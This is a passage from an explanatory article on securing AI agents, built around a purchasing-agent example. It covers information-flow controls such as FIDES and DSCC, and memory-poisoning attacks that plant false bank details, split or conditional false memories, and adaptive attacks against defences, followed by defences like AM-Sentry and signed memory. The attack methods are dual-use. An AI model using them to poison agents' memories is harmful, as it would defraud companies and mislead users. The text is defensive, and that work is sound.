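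Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent but never against FIDES with its policies switched on. An attacker could still distort a summary, for example by making it empty, because that breaks neither of its two policies.

Their test gave FIDES two advantages that a company may lack. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. They also assumed that all tool descriptions were trustworthy. A rug pull breaks that assumption, so a company that uses FIDES still needs to pin its tool definitions.

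Hostile code can defeat the labels too. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* notes that CaMeL and FIDES label a tool's reply mainly by the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. But a tool on the user's computer usually runs for the whole session and receives the inputs to every call. It could save a confidential price from one call and include it in a later reply, whose label would not reflect it.

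#### How a session's label changes

In July 2026, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, presented another Microsoft system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC). It gives the whole session one label, which depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read. The four levels are Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. Data can also carry a ban on leaving the organisation. After each read, the software updates the session as follows:

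new session label = the higher of the old session label and the data's label

A ban applies to the rest of the session once the agent has read any data that carries it.

Suppose the purchasing agent starts with two tools, one for reading product catalogues stored on the company's network and one for looking up invoices. Neither can send data outside the company. The bolt supplier's invoice shows a confidential discount, so the accounts department has labelled the invoice Confidential and prohibited sending it outside the company.

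| What the agent does | Label of the data | Session label afterwards | Ban on sending data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the session | – | Public | No |
| Reads a published bolt catalogue | Public | Public | No |
| Looks up the bolt supplier's invoice | Confidential | Confidential | Yes |
| Reads the catalogue again | Public | Confidential | Yes |

Reading the catalogue again doesn't lower the label, because the discount is still in the agent's context and could end up in anything it writes.

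An MCP server now adds a mail tool, which the company's security team has recorded as able to send data outside. The agent proposes using the tool to ask a competitor to beat the discounted price. Before running the call, DSCC compares the session with the tool's record. Because the session bans sending data outside and the tool can do that, DSCC refuses the call and ends the session. Nobody had to foresee this combination of tools, and the mail tool's description had no effect on the decision.

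DSCC also checks the tools before a session begins by combining their policies and keeping the strictest rule from each. If the mail tool had been there from the start, DSCC would have rejected the whole set for containing both a tool that handles Confidential data and one that sends data outside.

Schneider and colleagues tested this first check on a catalogue of 32 tools that shared 16 policies. In the default mode, which requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, DSCC blocked 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser mode, which lets tools with lower clearance handle sensitive data as long as it stays inside the organisation, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three.

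These figures count combinations in one catalogue and don't measure how many attacks DSCC would stop or how much useful work it would prevent. The researchers used only three invented scenarios to illustrate the checks made during a session. The policy for sending email was incompatible with all 15 of the others, so under these policies the purchasing agent could not both look up an invoice and write to a supplier in one session. The researchers suggest splitting long jobs into smaller parts, but someone must then decide what information may pass from one part to the next.

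#### When labels block too much

The refusal in the example was correct, but DSCC would also stop the agent from telling the bolt supplier about a mistake in the supplier's own invoice. FIDES can separate these cases because its labels can list who may read a piece of data. The invoice's label would name the company's staff and the bolt supplier, so the agent could discuss it with that supplier but not with a competitor. If the agent combined the invoice with a competitor's private quote, only people on both lists, here the company's own staff, could read the result.

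Even precise labels tend to become stricter as work continues, which researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks shared among several agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents kept more of the work free of restrictions, but no arrangement eliminated label creep. They conclude that such systems need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label. For the purchasing agent, a manager might release the invoice number and the disputed amount but not the discount.

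Software can also avoid some unnecessary restrictions. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and keeps only their labels. In its AgentDojo tests, this removed much of the label creep without letting any attack past an integrity policy. *APPA* (2026) suggests a permitted way to continue after a refusal. None of 720 attacks succeeded against it, and agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. With enforcement off, they completed at least 90% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded.

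### What the controls cost

The studies used different models and tasks, so most of their figures are not directly comparable. The figures for ToolFence and CaMeL are, because Li and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max.

| Control | Security result | Ordinary tasks completed | Delay | Policy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Blocks all changed code until approval | Tool unavailable until approval | Time to review each update | Review every update |
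| Uppala's proxy | Forbidden calls fell to 0% | From 12 points lower to 4 points higher than with a prompt alone | About 1.5 milliseconds per request for tools | Tag every tool and define each role |
| ToolFence | Attacks fell from 21.2% to 0% | Fell from 66.3% to 64.3% | 1.63 times the undefended time | Classify tools; a model writes each task's permissions |
| CaMeL | Attacks fell from 21.2% to 0% | Fell from 66.3% to 43.1% | 12.95 times the undefended time | Write a policy for each tool |
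| FIDES | Successful attacks fell from 152 to 0 | In banking tasks, fell from 98.8% to 52.5% | Extra calls to a second model | Label data and write rules for tools |
| DSCC | No test against attacks | Not tested | Not tested | Label data and write a six-part policy for each tool |

ToolFence looks clearly better than CaMeL here, though its own designers ran the comparison. The 200 test cases used to measure delay took an average of 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. For paying invoices, the unfinished tasks are a bigger problem than the delay, because a clerk would have to complete them.

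FIDES's completion rate in banking was also low partly because many of the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to prevent. The purchasing agent would face the same conflict whenever a supplier's email contained a legitimate request to change something. Better models can recover some of the other losses. In travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1, which used the placeholders better.

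A company with limited time could start with pinning and a proxy, which need little more than a list of approved tools and their uses. Permissions for each task would add the most protection for payments, since they check the payee as well as the tool. Information-flow control is more useful for keeping prices and contracts confidential, but it takes more work to set up because the company has to label its data.

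### Who labels the data and writes the policies?

All of these controls depend on someone describing the tools and data correctly. If the security team had recorded the new mail tool as internal, DSCC would have let the agent send the discount to the competitor. *SPA* notes that CaMeL's guarantees similarly hold only if the policy for each tool is correct and complete.

Schneider and colleagues propose that a central security team define the labels and set minimum levels, while each tool's developers write its policy because they know best what data it handles. The researchers acknowledge that developers have a reason to choose the most permissive policy that lets their tool run smoothly, so they want the central team to audit these policies. An outside developer has an even stronger reason to choose a permissive policy and may be dishonest, so the purchasing company should check the developer's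 description of a mail tool.

The accounts department knows which prices are confidential, so it could label invoices, while the security team could record which tools can send data outside. As with approval rules, the purchasing agent should do neither task. Anything without a label should count as both confidential and untrusted. This will cause some needless refusals at first, but staff will notice those and can correct them, whereas they may never notice a leak.

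The labels also need updating when the tools change. If an update lets the invoice tool email a copy to the supplier, the tool's old record is wrong, even if the developer meant no harm. When a tool's hash changes, the company should therefore review the tool's policy as well as its code before switching it back on.

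## How does stored memory let attackers poison an agent?

Payment checks usually compare a payment with information the company already trusts, such as the bank details it holds for a supplier. The purchasing agent keeps those details in its long-term memory, much of which it writes itself, partly from outsiders' emails. If a fraudster gets a false account number into that memory, the agent can later use an unchanged payment tool to pay a real invoice for the right amount and still send the money to the fraudster.

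### How memory poisoning differs from poisoning training data

"Poisoning" also refers to attacks on training data, in which an attacker plants false or hostile examples in the text a developer uses to train a model. Training on these examples changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The change affects everyone who uses the model, and the developer may have to retrain it to remove the effect.

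Memory poisoning puts false information in a store that the agent consults and leaves the model unchanged, so it affects only the people and sessions that share that store. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) took cases in which an agent had retrieved a false record and given the answer the attacker wanted, then removed the record and repeated the request to the same model. The agent then answered correctly in 89% to 96% of these cases, depending on the type of attack.

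This makes poisoned memory easier to repair than a poisoned model, if someone knows which record is false. The agent may also have copied the false information into a summary or another note, where it would remain after the original was deleted.

The attack often begins with a prompt injection, but the hostile text has to reach the agent only once. After that, the agent retrieves the false information from its own memory.

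### From a supplier's email to a payment

A poisoned memory does harm only if the agent writes it, retrieves it later and then uses it. The purchasing agent might go through these steps over several weeks.

On 2 March, a fraudster posing as the bolt supplier's accounts department emails the company. The email mentions a real order and gives a new bank account for future invoices. The agent is sorting mail and has nothing to pay, but it saves a note that the supplier's account has changed. The note doesn't record that the new account number came from an unverified email.

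On 26 March, a clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The harness searches the memory store for relevant entries and adds the note to the context. The model then proposes paying $8,000 to the new account. Both the clerk's request and the invoice are real. If a manager has to approve the payment, the approval screen may show the fraudster's account as the one on file.

The attack can fail at any of these steps. The agent might not save the email. The search might return an older note with the real account number, or the model might detect a conflict between two notes and ask the clerk which is right.

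The closest experiment to this story is in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026). In one scenario, an attacker emails an office assistant to say that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when its user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. Before each attack, the memory held notes from a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events.

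The agents stored about 98% of the false messages, and these later changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time on average. The storage rate is high partly because most of these memory systems are designed to keep something from every interaction, so a more selective agent would store less. The models tested were also small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and the strongest models could give different results.

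The wording of the message affected how often the attack worked. Torres and colleagues also tried a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo. The agents stored it about as often, but it took effect in a later session at most 16.7% of the time, mainly because the memory search seldom returned it. Many memory systems retrieve entries whose meaning resembles the current request. An attacker who can guess that a clerk will ask about paying the bolt supplier can therefore write a note that resembles that request without seeing the memory store.

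### Four ways into memory

An agent can write to its memory for several reasons, and an attacker can exploit each of them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four "write channels", which differ in what prompts the agent to write and in what determines the content.

Material the agent reads can contain an explicit instruction to remember a piece of information, which the agent obeys as if its user had given it. In a less direct version, the instruction takes effect only when the user next agrees to something. A clerk who answers "yes" to a routine question could then appear to have approved a new bank account.

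Developers often give an agent a standing policy to save anything useful. For example, a fraudster emails a purchasing agent a false new account number for a supplier, and the agent judges it useful and saves it. The email contains no instruction that a filter could recognise, because the fraudster only has to state a false fact. An attacker can also supply a false description of how someone completed a similar task, which the agent may save as a precedent.

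**Summarisation of a long context.** When the context grows too long or a session ends, some agents summarise it and store the summary. The summary could mix the clerk's instructions with a supplier's claims without recording which came from whom. An attacker can repeat a claim in several places to make it look important enough to keep. They can also send a long document that fills the context and triggers a summary while the claim is still in it.

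**Turning experience into a procedure.** After an unfamiliar task, some agents save the steps they took so they can reuse them. If the purchasing agent once confirmed new bank details on a website the fraudster named, it could save that visit as a normal part of changing any supplier's details. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat a run without errors as evidence that every step was right, so repeated use can entrench a harmful step.

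Dash and colleagues built 3,240 attacks that used these channels and tried them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and HERMES is an agent from Nous Research that writes procedures for itself. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers judged success only by whether the false entry, or a paraphrase of it, was in the agent's memory after the session. By this measure, the average attack success rate was 50.46%.

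Their second measure, the "retrieval success rate", is the share of stored entries that changed the agent's behaviour when a user made a related request in a later session. It averaged 41.05% but varied widely between attacks and between the two agents.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: then used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to remember | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
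| Request that waits for the user to agree | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| False fact | Standing policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Repeated claim | Summarisation | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Harmful step in a task | Experience into procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

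Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the share of attempts that changed the agent's behaviour. That share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, so the overall figure of 50.46% describes neither agent well. The attack closest to the fraudulent bank details is planting a false fact, which would work in about 1 in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than 1 in 4 on HERMES.

Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. The features that help HERMES remember useful information also help an attacker. HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and summarises sooner. It also puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

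These tests used only one model. In the tests with email, Slack messages and web pages, Dash and colleagues also labelled the hostile material as external data and told the agent not to trust it. An agent reading an ordinary mailbox may get no such warning, so the rates could be higher in practice.

### How often does the whole attack succeed?

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how six leading models write, retrieve and use false memories. They created 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory an attacker might want to plant. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was meant to change an agent's actions, for instance to make it send files to an outsider.

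To produce the attack, the researchers had one language model propose hostile text and another explain why some versions failed. They repeated this until they had a template they could add to almost any document. The resulting attack worked much better than a simpler one from earlier research. When GPT-5.4 managed its own memory, the new attack planted 97% of the action memories, compared with 3% for the simpler one.

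The experiment covered two memory designs. In one, the agent's model selects what to save by calling a memory tool. In the other, a separate model, the memory manager, processes the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. The manager received the user's question and the agent's answer but not the document, so an attack could work only if the agent repeated the false information in its answer.

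In the second half of the experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories into a store alongside genuine ones and started new sessions without the hostile document. Half of the new tasks were related to the false memory. The table shows the results for action memories. Its storage rates are for memory that the model managed itself, and its other columns cover only related tasks.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved after storage | Used after retrieval | Whole attack |
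|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | Not reported |

The final column should be close to the product of the other three. For Kimi K2.6:

0.81 × 0.95 × 0.82 ≈ 0.63

This is slightly below the 66% the researchers report for the whole attack. They calculated that figure only from cases with related tasks, where Kimi stored 83% of the false memories. For GPT-5.4, the product is 79%, well above the reported 63%, because its storage rate in the end-to-end analysis was 81% instead of 97%. The reported end-to-end rates are more reliable, because multiplying the rates for each stage works only when they all come from the same cases.

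#### Why storage rates overstate the risk

GPT-5.4 stored the poisoned memory 97% of the time, but the attacker gains nothing until the agent acts on it. The whole attack succeeded 63% of the time on related tasks and 3% of the time on unrelated ones. Across the five models with end-to-end results, success rates ranged from 3% to 66% on related tasks and from 0% to 5% on unrelated ones.

The researchers chose the later tasks, which a real attacker usually can't do. Suppose one in ten of an agent's tasks concerns the subject of the false memory. With GPT-5.4's rates, the chance that the attack changes a randomly chosen task would be about 9%:

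0.1 × 63% + 0.9 × 3% = 9%

The attacker must also get the document to the agent, and the experiment assumed that this had happened. Pulipaka and colleagues counted the agent's attempted actions as well as its completed ones. A bank that accepted payments only to registered accounts, for example, could still stop the purchasing agent from paying the fraudster.

A poisoned memory can harm a purchasing agent's company even if it affects only related tasks. A fraudster who plants a false account number for the bolt supplier only needs the agent to retrieve it when the company pays for bolts, which it does regularly.

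How the harness retrieves memories also affects the risk. In the main tests, a memory manager selected which entries the agent saw and left out most of the false ones when the task was unrelated. Some products instead put every stored memory into the context. With that design, the attack succeeded in up to 11% of unrelated tasks.

#### Models that resist one kind of memory may accept another

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better than the other models in the table, but only for memories about actions. It stored 64.2% of the false preferences, beliefs and personal details, and 52% of these attacks eventually influenced its answers in related conversations, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A competitor of the bolt supplier might therefore find it easier to make the purchasing agent remember that the company prefers the competitor's bolts than to make it forward confidential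 invoices.

The setup around the model also affected how many false memories were stored. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all the false preferences when the researchers imitated OpenAI's way of presenting documents and memory tools, but fewer when they imitated Anthropic's or Google's. When a separate manager model wrote the memories, the choice of manager mattered more than the choice of agent. In a smaller test, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored 24.3% of the false memories as the manager, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stored 63.8%. A company that checks only which model runs its agent could miss the component that decides what the agent remembers.

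Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on public chat websites. They planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The attack therefore works on finished products, but these rates are a poor guide to how often a new attack would work, because the researchers selected attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

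### How the storage format changes the result

Gao and colleagues compared three ways of storing the same information. One kept each message whole. Another split each message into separate facts, each in its own record. The third kept the original messages and added shorter notes and a summary. They tested 1,227 cases on ten models, giving each model the three records that shared the most words with its current task.

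| Storage format | Answers that matched the attacker's aim |
|---|---|
| Whole passages | 67.9% |
| Originals with notes and a summary | 63.1% |
| Separate facts | 56.6% |

Storing a whole passage in memory keeps the false claim together with the explanation that makes it believable. Splitting the passage into individual facts can separate the two, and a search may then return only a harmless fragment. For example, it might return a note about the bolt supplier's "new account" without the account number. But more than half of the attacks still get through when memory is stored as individual facts, so the format offers little protection by itself.

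These percentages don't measure how hard it is to get a false record into memory, because the memory systems in this comparison accepted every one. The models also gave short written answers and did not use tools. Before the tests, reviewers discarded or rewrote cases in which the planted information did not reliably have the intended effect, which probably raised the percentages. The comparison between formats is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

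Torres and colleagues similarly found that Mem0 and ExpeL, the two memory systems that transformed messages before saving them, sometimes lost the false information in the process. ExpeL stores past sequences of actions as examples to learn from, and its agents were the least likely overall to act on a false memory, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. But agents using it followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time, so choosing a storage format because it resists one attack can leave an agent exposed to another.

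#### False memories in several pieces

An attacker can also split a falsehood across several messages. One email might tell the purchasing agent that the bolt supplier has a new collections department. Another might say that the department handles overdue invoices, and a later one might give its bank account. None of these messages tells the agent to redirect the supplier's payments, but if it retrieves all three while paying an overdue invoice, it may decide to send the money to the new account.

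In the tests by Gao and colleagues, such divided attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a single false record. Divided attacks depend on the search returning every piece, and their success rate rose sharply when the researchers gave the model more records. Retrieving more of an agent's memory to inform it can therefore also make it easier to mislead.

The most successful attacks, which worked 76.7% of the time, used a memory that applied only under a certain condition. For the purchasing agent, such a memory could be a false note about how to handle payments at the end of the financial year. The note would have no effect on an ordinary invoice in March but could redirect a large payment in December.

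### What the delay changes

When an ordinary prompt injection causes a bad payment, the hostile email is usually in the record of the same session. With a poisoned memory, the record of the 26 March session contains only a note from the company's own agent, and someone may since have deleted the email that prompted the note. Unless the memory store records where each entry came from (its provenance), an investigator has to search every message the agent read before that date.

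The delay can also make a compromised agent look safe. Suppose the company tests the purchasing agent on 15 March by asking it to match invoices and write to suppliers. Neither task uses the false account number, so the agent passes. A test would reveal the problem only if it included a payment to the bolt supplier, and nobody has a reason to choose that supplier.

Even when an agent ignores a false memory, it may not warn anyone. In the action tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, most agents that didn't follow the memory completed the user's task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly refused in 49 of 200 tests, while the other five models each refused in 1 to 12. An entry that the agent neither reports nor deletes stays in the store for a later task.

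One false entry can therefore get many chances to work. Suppose the purchasing agent has stored the fraudster's account number and has a 6% chance of using it each time it pays the supplier, close to OpenClaw's rate for false facts. If the payments were independent, the chance of at least one payment to the fraudster over 20 invoices would be:

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

Real payments would not be fully independent. An agent that prefers the older, genuine note once may do so every time, which would make the true figure much lower. But an experiment with a single follow-up task can't detect how the risk builds up over repeated payments. Its result may overstate the risk to the next task and understate the risk over a year.

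The first bad payment may lead to more. The purchasing agent might save a record that it successfully paid the supplier at the new account. That record would appear to confirm the original note, although both depend on the same email.

### Attacks through a shared memory

In the attacks so far, an outsider sends material that the agent reads. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier attack, MINJA, which assumes that the attacker can use the agent. The agent saves its past questions and reasoning as examples in a memory that several users share. Without editing the memory directly, the attacker asks questions that lead the agent to save faulty reasoning. When another user asks something similar, the agent may retrieve that reasoning and repeat the fault, for example by looking up the wrong patient's records in a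 hospital.

MINJA reportedly got more than 95% of its malicious records into memory, and about 70% of its attacks succeeded. In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues questioned the conditions behind those figures in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They tested the attack on an agent that answers questions about electronic health records, varying what its memory already contained. The attack was much less effective when the memory held genuine records from earlier use. The context has room for only a few records, so malicious ones are more likely to be included when the memory is almost empty and few genuine records compete with them.

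Later experiments complicate this finding. When Pulipaka and colleagues compared agents with and without genuine memories, storage rates usually differed little, and the difference did not always favour the agents with memories. However, that comparison concerns storing memories, while the health-records study points to competition between memories during retrieval. Torres and colleagues tested agents that had a week's worth of genuine notes. Those using GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still retrieved the false memory about 94% of the time.

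The kind of memory may explain the difference. A hospital agent could have hundreds of past questions that resemble a new one, but the purchasing agent may have only one genuine note about the bolt supplier's bank account. A false note would compete with few genuine ones, and the agent might even prefer it because it is newer. A week is also a short time, and none of these experiments shows what would happen in a store built up over several years.

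Torres and colleagues consider MINJA's assumptions impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the agent. This objection is fair for a personal assistant, which normally has one user, but weaker for an agent that serves many people. If the company let its suppliers ask the purchasing agent about late payments and kept those conversations in the same memory as the clerks' work, a dishonest supplier would have the access MINJA requires.

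### Are attackers using memory poisoning?

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning in practice comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described "AI recommendation poisoning" in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Clicking it opens the assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 different such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries.

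Microsoft counted attempts by businesses to promote themselves. These attempts show that ordinary companies considered the method worth trying, but not that anyone clicked a link, that an assistant stored anything or that a later recommendation changed. If a clerk used such a button while researching bolt suppliers, the purchasing agent's later comparison of prices and quality could favour one supplier without the clerk knowing why.

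Security researchers have also looked for weaknesses in agent memory before criminals could exploit them. In Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code, a malicious software package altered the agent's memory files, and the changes influenced it in later sessions and other projects. Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, which changed the product. The attack shows that code a developer installs can plant a false memory even if the agent saves nothing itself, so filtering every email and web page would not catch it. Dash and colleagues also cite researchers' reports of memory attacks on Google's Gemini and on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications.

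In November 2026, IT Pro reported the view that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely. This fits the public record, which contains many demonstrations but little evidence of theft. Fraudsters probably have easier methods, such as sending false bank details directly to a human clerk, as they did long before companies used agents.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for an attack with immediate effects. If the purchasing agent paid a fraudster because of a note it had saved from an email weeks earlier, the company might record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud or a mistake by the agent. To identify it as memory poisoning, someone would have to find the note and trace it back to the email.

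## How can an agent's memory be protected?

Giving the purchasing agent no long-term memory would end memory poisoning, but clerks would have to repeat every supplier's terms and contacts in each session. A company that wants to keep the memory can intervene at four points: before the agent writes a note, while the note is in storage, when the agent retrieves it, and before the agent acts on it. Most of the earlier checks depend on whether a note looks suspicious, while a check just before a payment can be based on where the account number came from.

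### Before the agent writes a note

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions in documents to save memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried this, it stopped their attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro but barely affected four of the other five models. They then tried to improve the instruction with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. To make the test harder, they searched again for an effective attack, this time giving the search access to the format of the defended prompt. The table shows how many false preferences, beliefs and personal details each model stored.

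| Model | No defence | Optimised instructions | Optimised instructions, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 21.8% or 25.2% (the paper gives both) |

The optimised instructions nearly eliminated the original attack on most models, but the adapted attack succeeded ten times as often on Kimi K2.6. Another defence wrapped outside content in tags marking it as untrusted. With these tags, an adapted attack got content stored in memory 3.2% of the time on Kimi and 84.0% of the time on GPT-5.4. A company therefore has to test such a defence on the model it uses and retest it when it changes models.

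The optimised instructions did not stop models from saving what users directly asked them to remember. But the purchasing agent also needs to save facts from suppliers' emails, such as a new delivery address, and an instruction to distrust documents could discourage that.

#### Why filters miss plausible facts

A company can also filter text before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on their memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable patterns such as explicit commands, but only 42.50% of those that relied on plausible false content. Training or adapting the filters for memory attacks helped little. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 38.33% to 47.67%, while PromptArmor's fell to 61.60%.

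A notice that a supplier has changed banks reads the same whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote it, so a filter can't detect the fraud from the text. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) argues formally that if attackers can always write fluent text on the subject of a future request, no useful filter that judges only a note's content can guarantee to keep their notes out of the agent's memory.

#### Limiting what the agent may save

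A write policy can consider a note's source and purpose as well as its wording. Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which offers three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a judge model gives each proposed note four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary software combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × expected future use + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves the note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction but only 0.1 for contact information, and an email from an untrusted source has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email to change how the agent pays suppliers would have a risk of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the software would reject it.

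The fraudster's new account number could pass. If the judge classed it as contact information, its risk would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Its usefulness would be 0.6 if the judge considered it essential for future payments, even with a reliability of zero.

The strictest level would be more likely to stop the note, because it also checks whether a note could change the agent's behaviour or contradicts other memories. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. But a strict policy may also reject true notes, because a genuine change of bank contradicts the old record too.

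Dash and colleagues recommend defining precisely what an agent may store. The purchasing agent doesn't need to store account numbers. It could remember a supplier's usual contact and delivery times, and read the account number from a register that only the accounts department can change. Its memory would still be almost as useful.

### While the note is in storage

An attacker who gets into the memory database can add notes without going through the agent. In Sharma's defence, called SMSR, a server gives each note a signature, which is a code computed from the note, the session, the time and a secret key. The agent ignores any note without a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, this cut the success rate of notes planted directly in the database from 93–100% to zero, and the agent answered ordinary questions as well as before. The defence could also protect against malicious software that alters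 memory files, as in Cisco's MemoryTrap attack, unless the software could reach the signing service.

Signing does nothing about the fraudster's email. The purchasing agent writes that note itself, so the server signs it like any other.

#### Separating users

Giving each user a separate store would block attacks through shared memory, such as MINJA, but one clerk's discovery that a supplier always delivers late would no longer help the others. A compromise is to keep conversations private and let authorised staff copy checked facts into a shared store. Sharma also suggests limiting how many notes each user can add and rejecting near-duplicates, which would make it harder to flood a shared store.

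Separation wouldn't stop the false bank detail, because the email arrives in a mailbox that the agent reads for the clerks.

#### Letting notes expire

Making notes expire limits how long a false one can do harm. Sharma suggests replacing the signing key every 30 to 90 days, which would invalidate all older notes, including the true ones. The purchasing agent uses the fraudster's account number 24 days after saving it, so even a 30-day limit would be too long to prevent this.

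Deleting notes by age could make matters worse, because the genuine account number is older than the false one and would be deleted first, leaving the agent with only the fraudster's. A better rule would delete unconfirmed notes from outsiders after a few days and require staff to reconfirm trusted ones periodically. The agent would then lose some useful information from emails, but a clerk could keep a note by confirming it.

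### When the agent retrieves the note

In AM-Sentry's second stage, a model reviews each retrieved note and drops any that is irrelevant, contains instructions, contradicts trusted information or repeats an outsider's claim that nobody can verify. This could catch the false account number if the store also held a trusted record of the real one.

SMSR also limits the influence of any single note. It retrieves the 20 notes most relevant to a request, draws five at random, and asks the model to answer using only those. It repeats this until it has five answers. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

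If one of the 20 notes is poisoned, each random draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five draws is:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This is an upper limit on the attack's success rate, because it assumes the model always follows the poisoned note. In 450 trials the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. But the limit rises to 40.2% with two poisoned notes and 68.4% with three, so an attacker who can plant several notes could still succeed. The full defence also requires ten model calls per question instead of one, and it reduced the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%.

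This method would work badly for the purchasing agent. If the store has only one genuine note of the bolt supplier's account number, that note also appears in only a quarter of the draws, so most answers would lack the number. The judge would also have to recognise a malicious answer without knowing the right account.

Sharma compared SMSR with a version of A-MemGuard that answers once with memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two conflict. Only 3.8% of attacks succeeded against this version. But a model without memory has no access to any supplier's account number, so this check could discard true notes along with false ones.

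#### Removing access to memory

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested a more drastic measure, removing the tool that reads stored notes, on nine open-weight models. Each model had read a document and saved its false compliance rule, which said to copy emails to an outside address. Removing the tool cut the attack success rate to zero for eight of the models. Adding security rules to the prompt instead left the rate at 77.8%.

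Even without that tool, an agent can sometimes recover the false rule. In a separate test, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI found the original document again and rebuilt the rule from it. The attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of their runs.

Blocking access also removes the benefit of memory. In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a simulated version of this defence blocked all three attacks but prevented all four ordinary tasks.

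### Before the agent acts on the note

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) presents TMA-NM, a defence that lets an agent read doubtful notes but restricts the actions it can take based on them. TMA-NM extends information-flow control from a single session to long-term memory.

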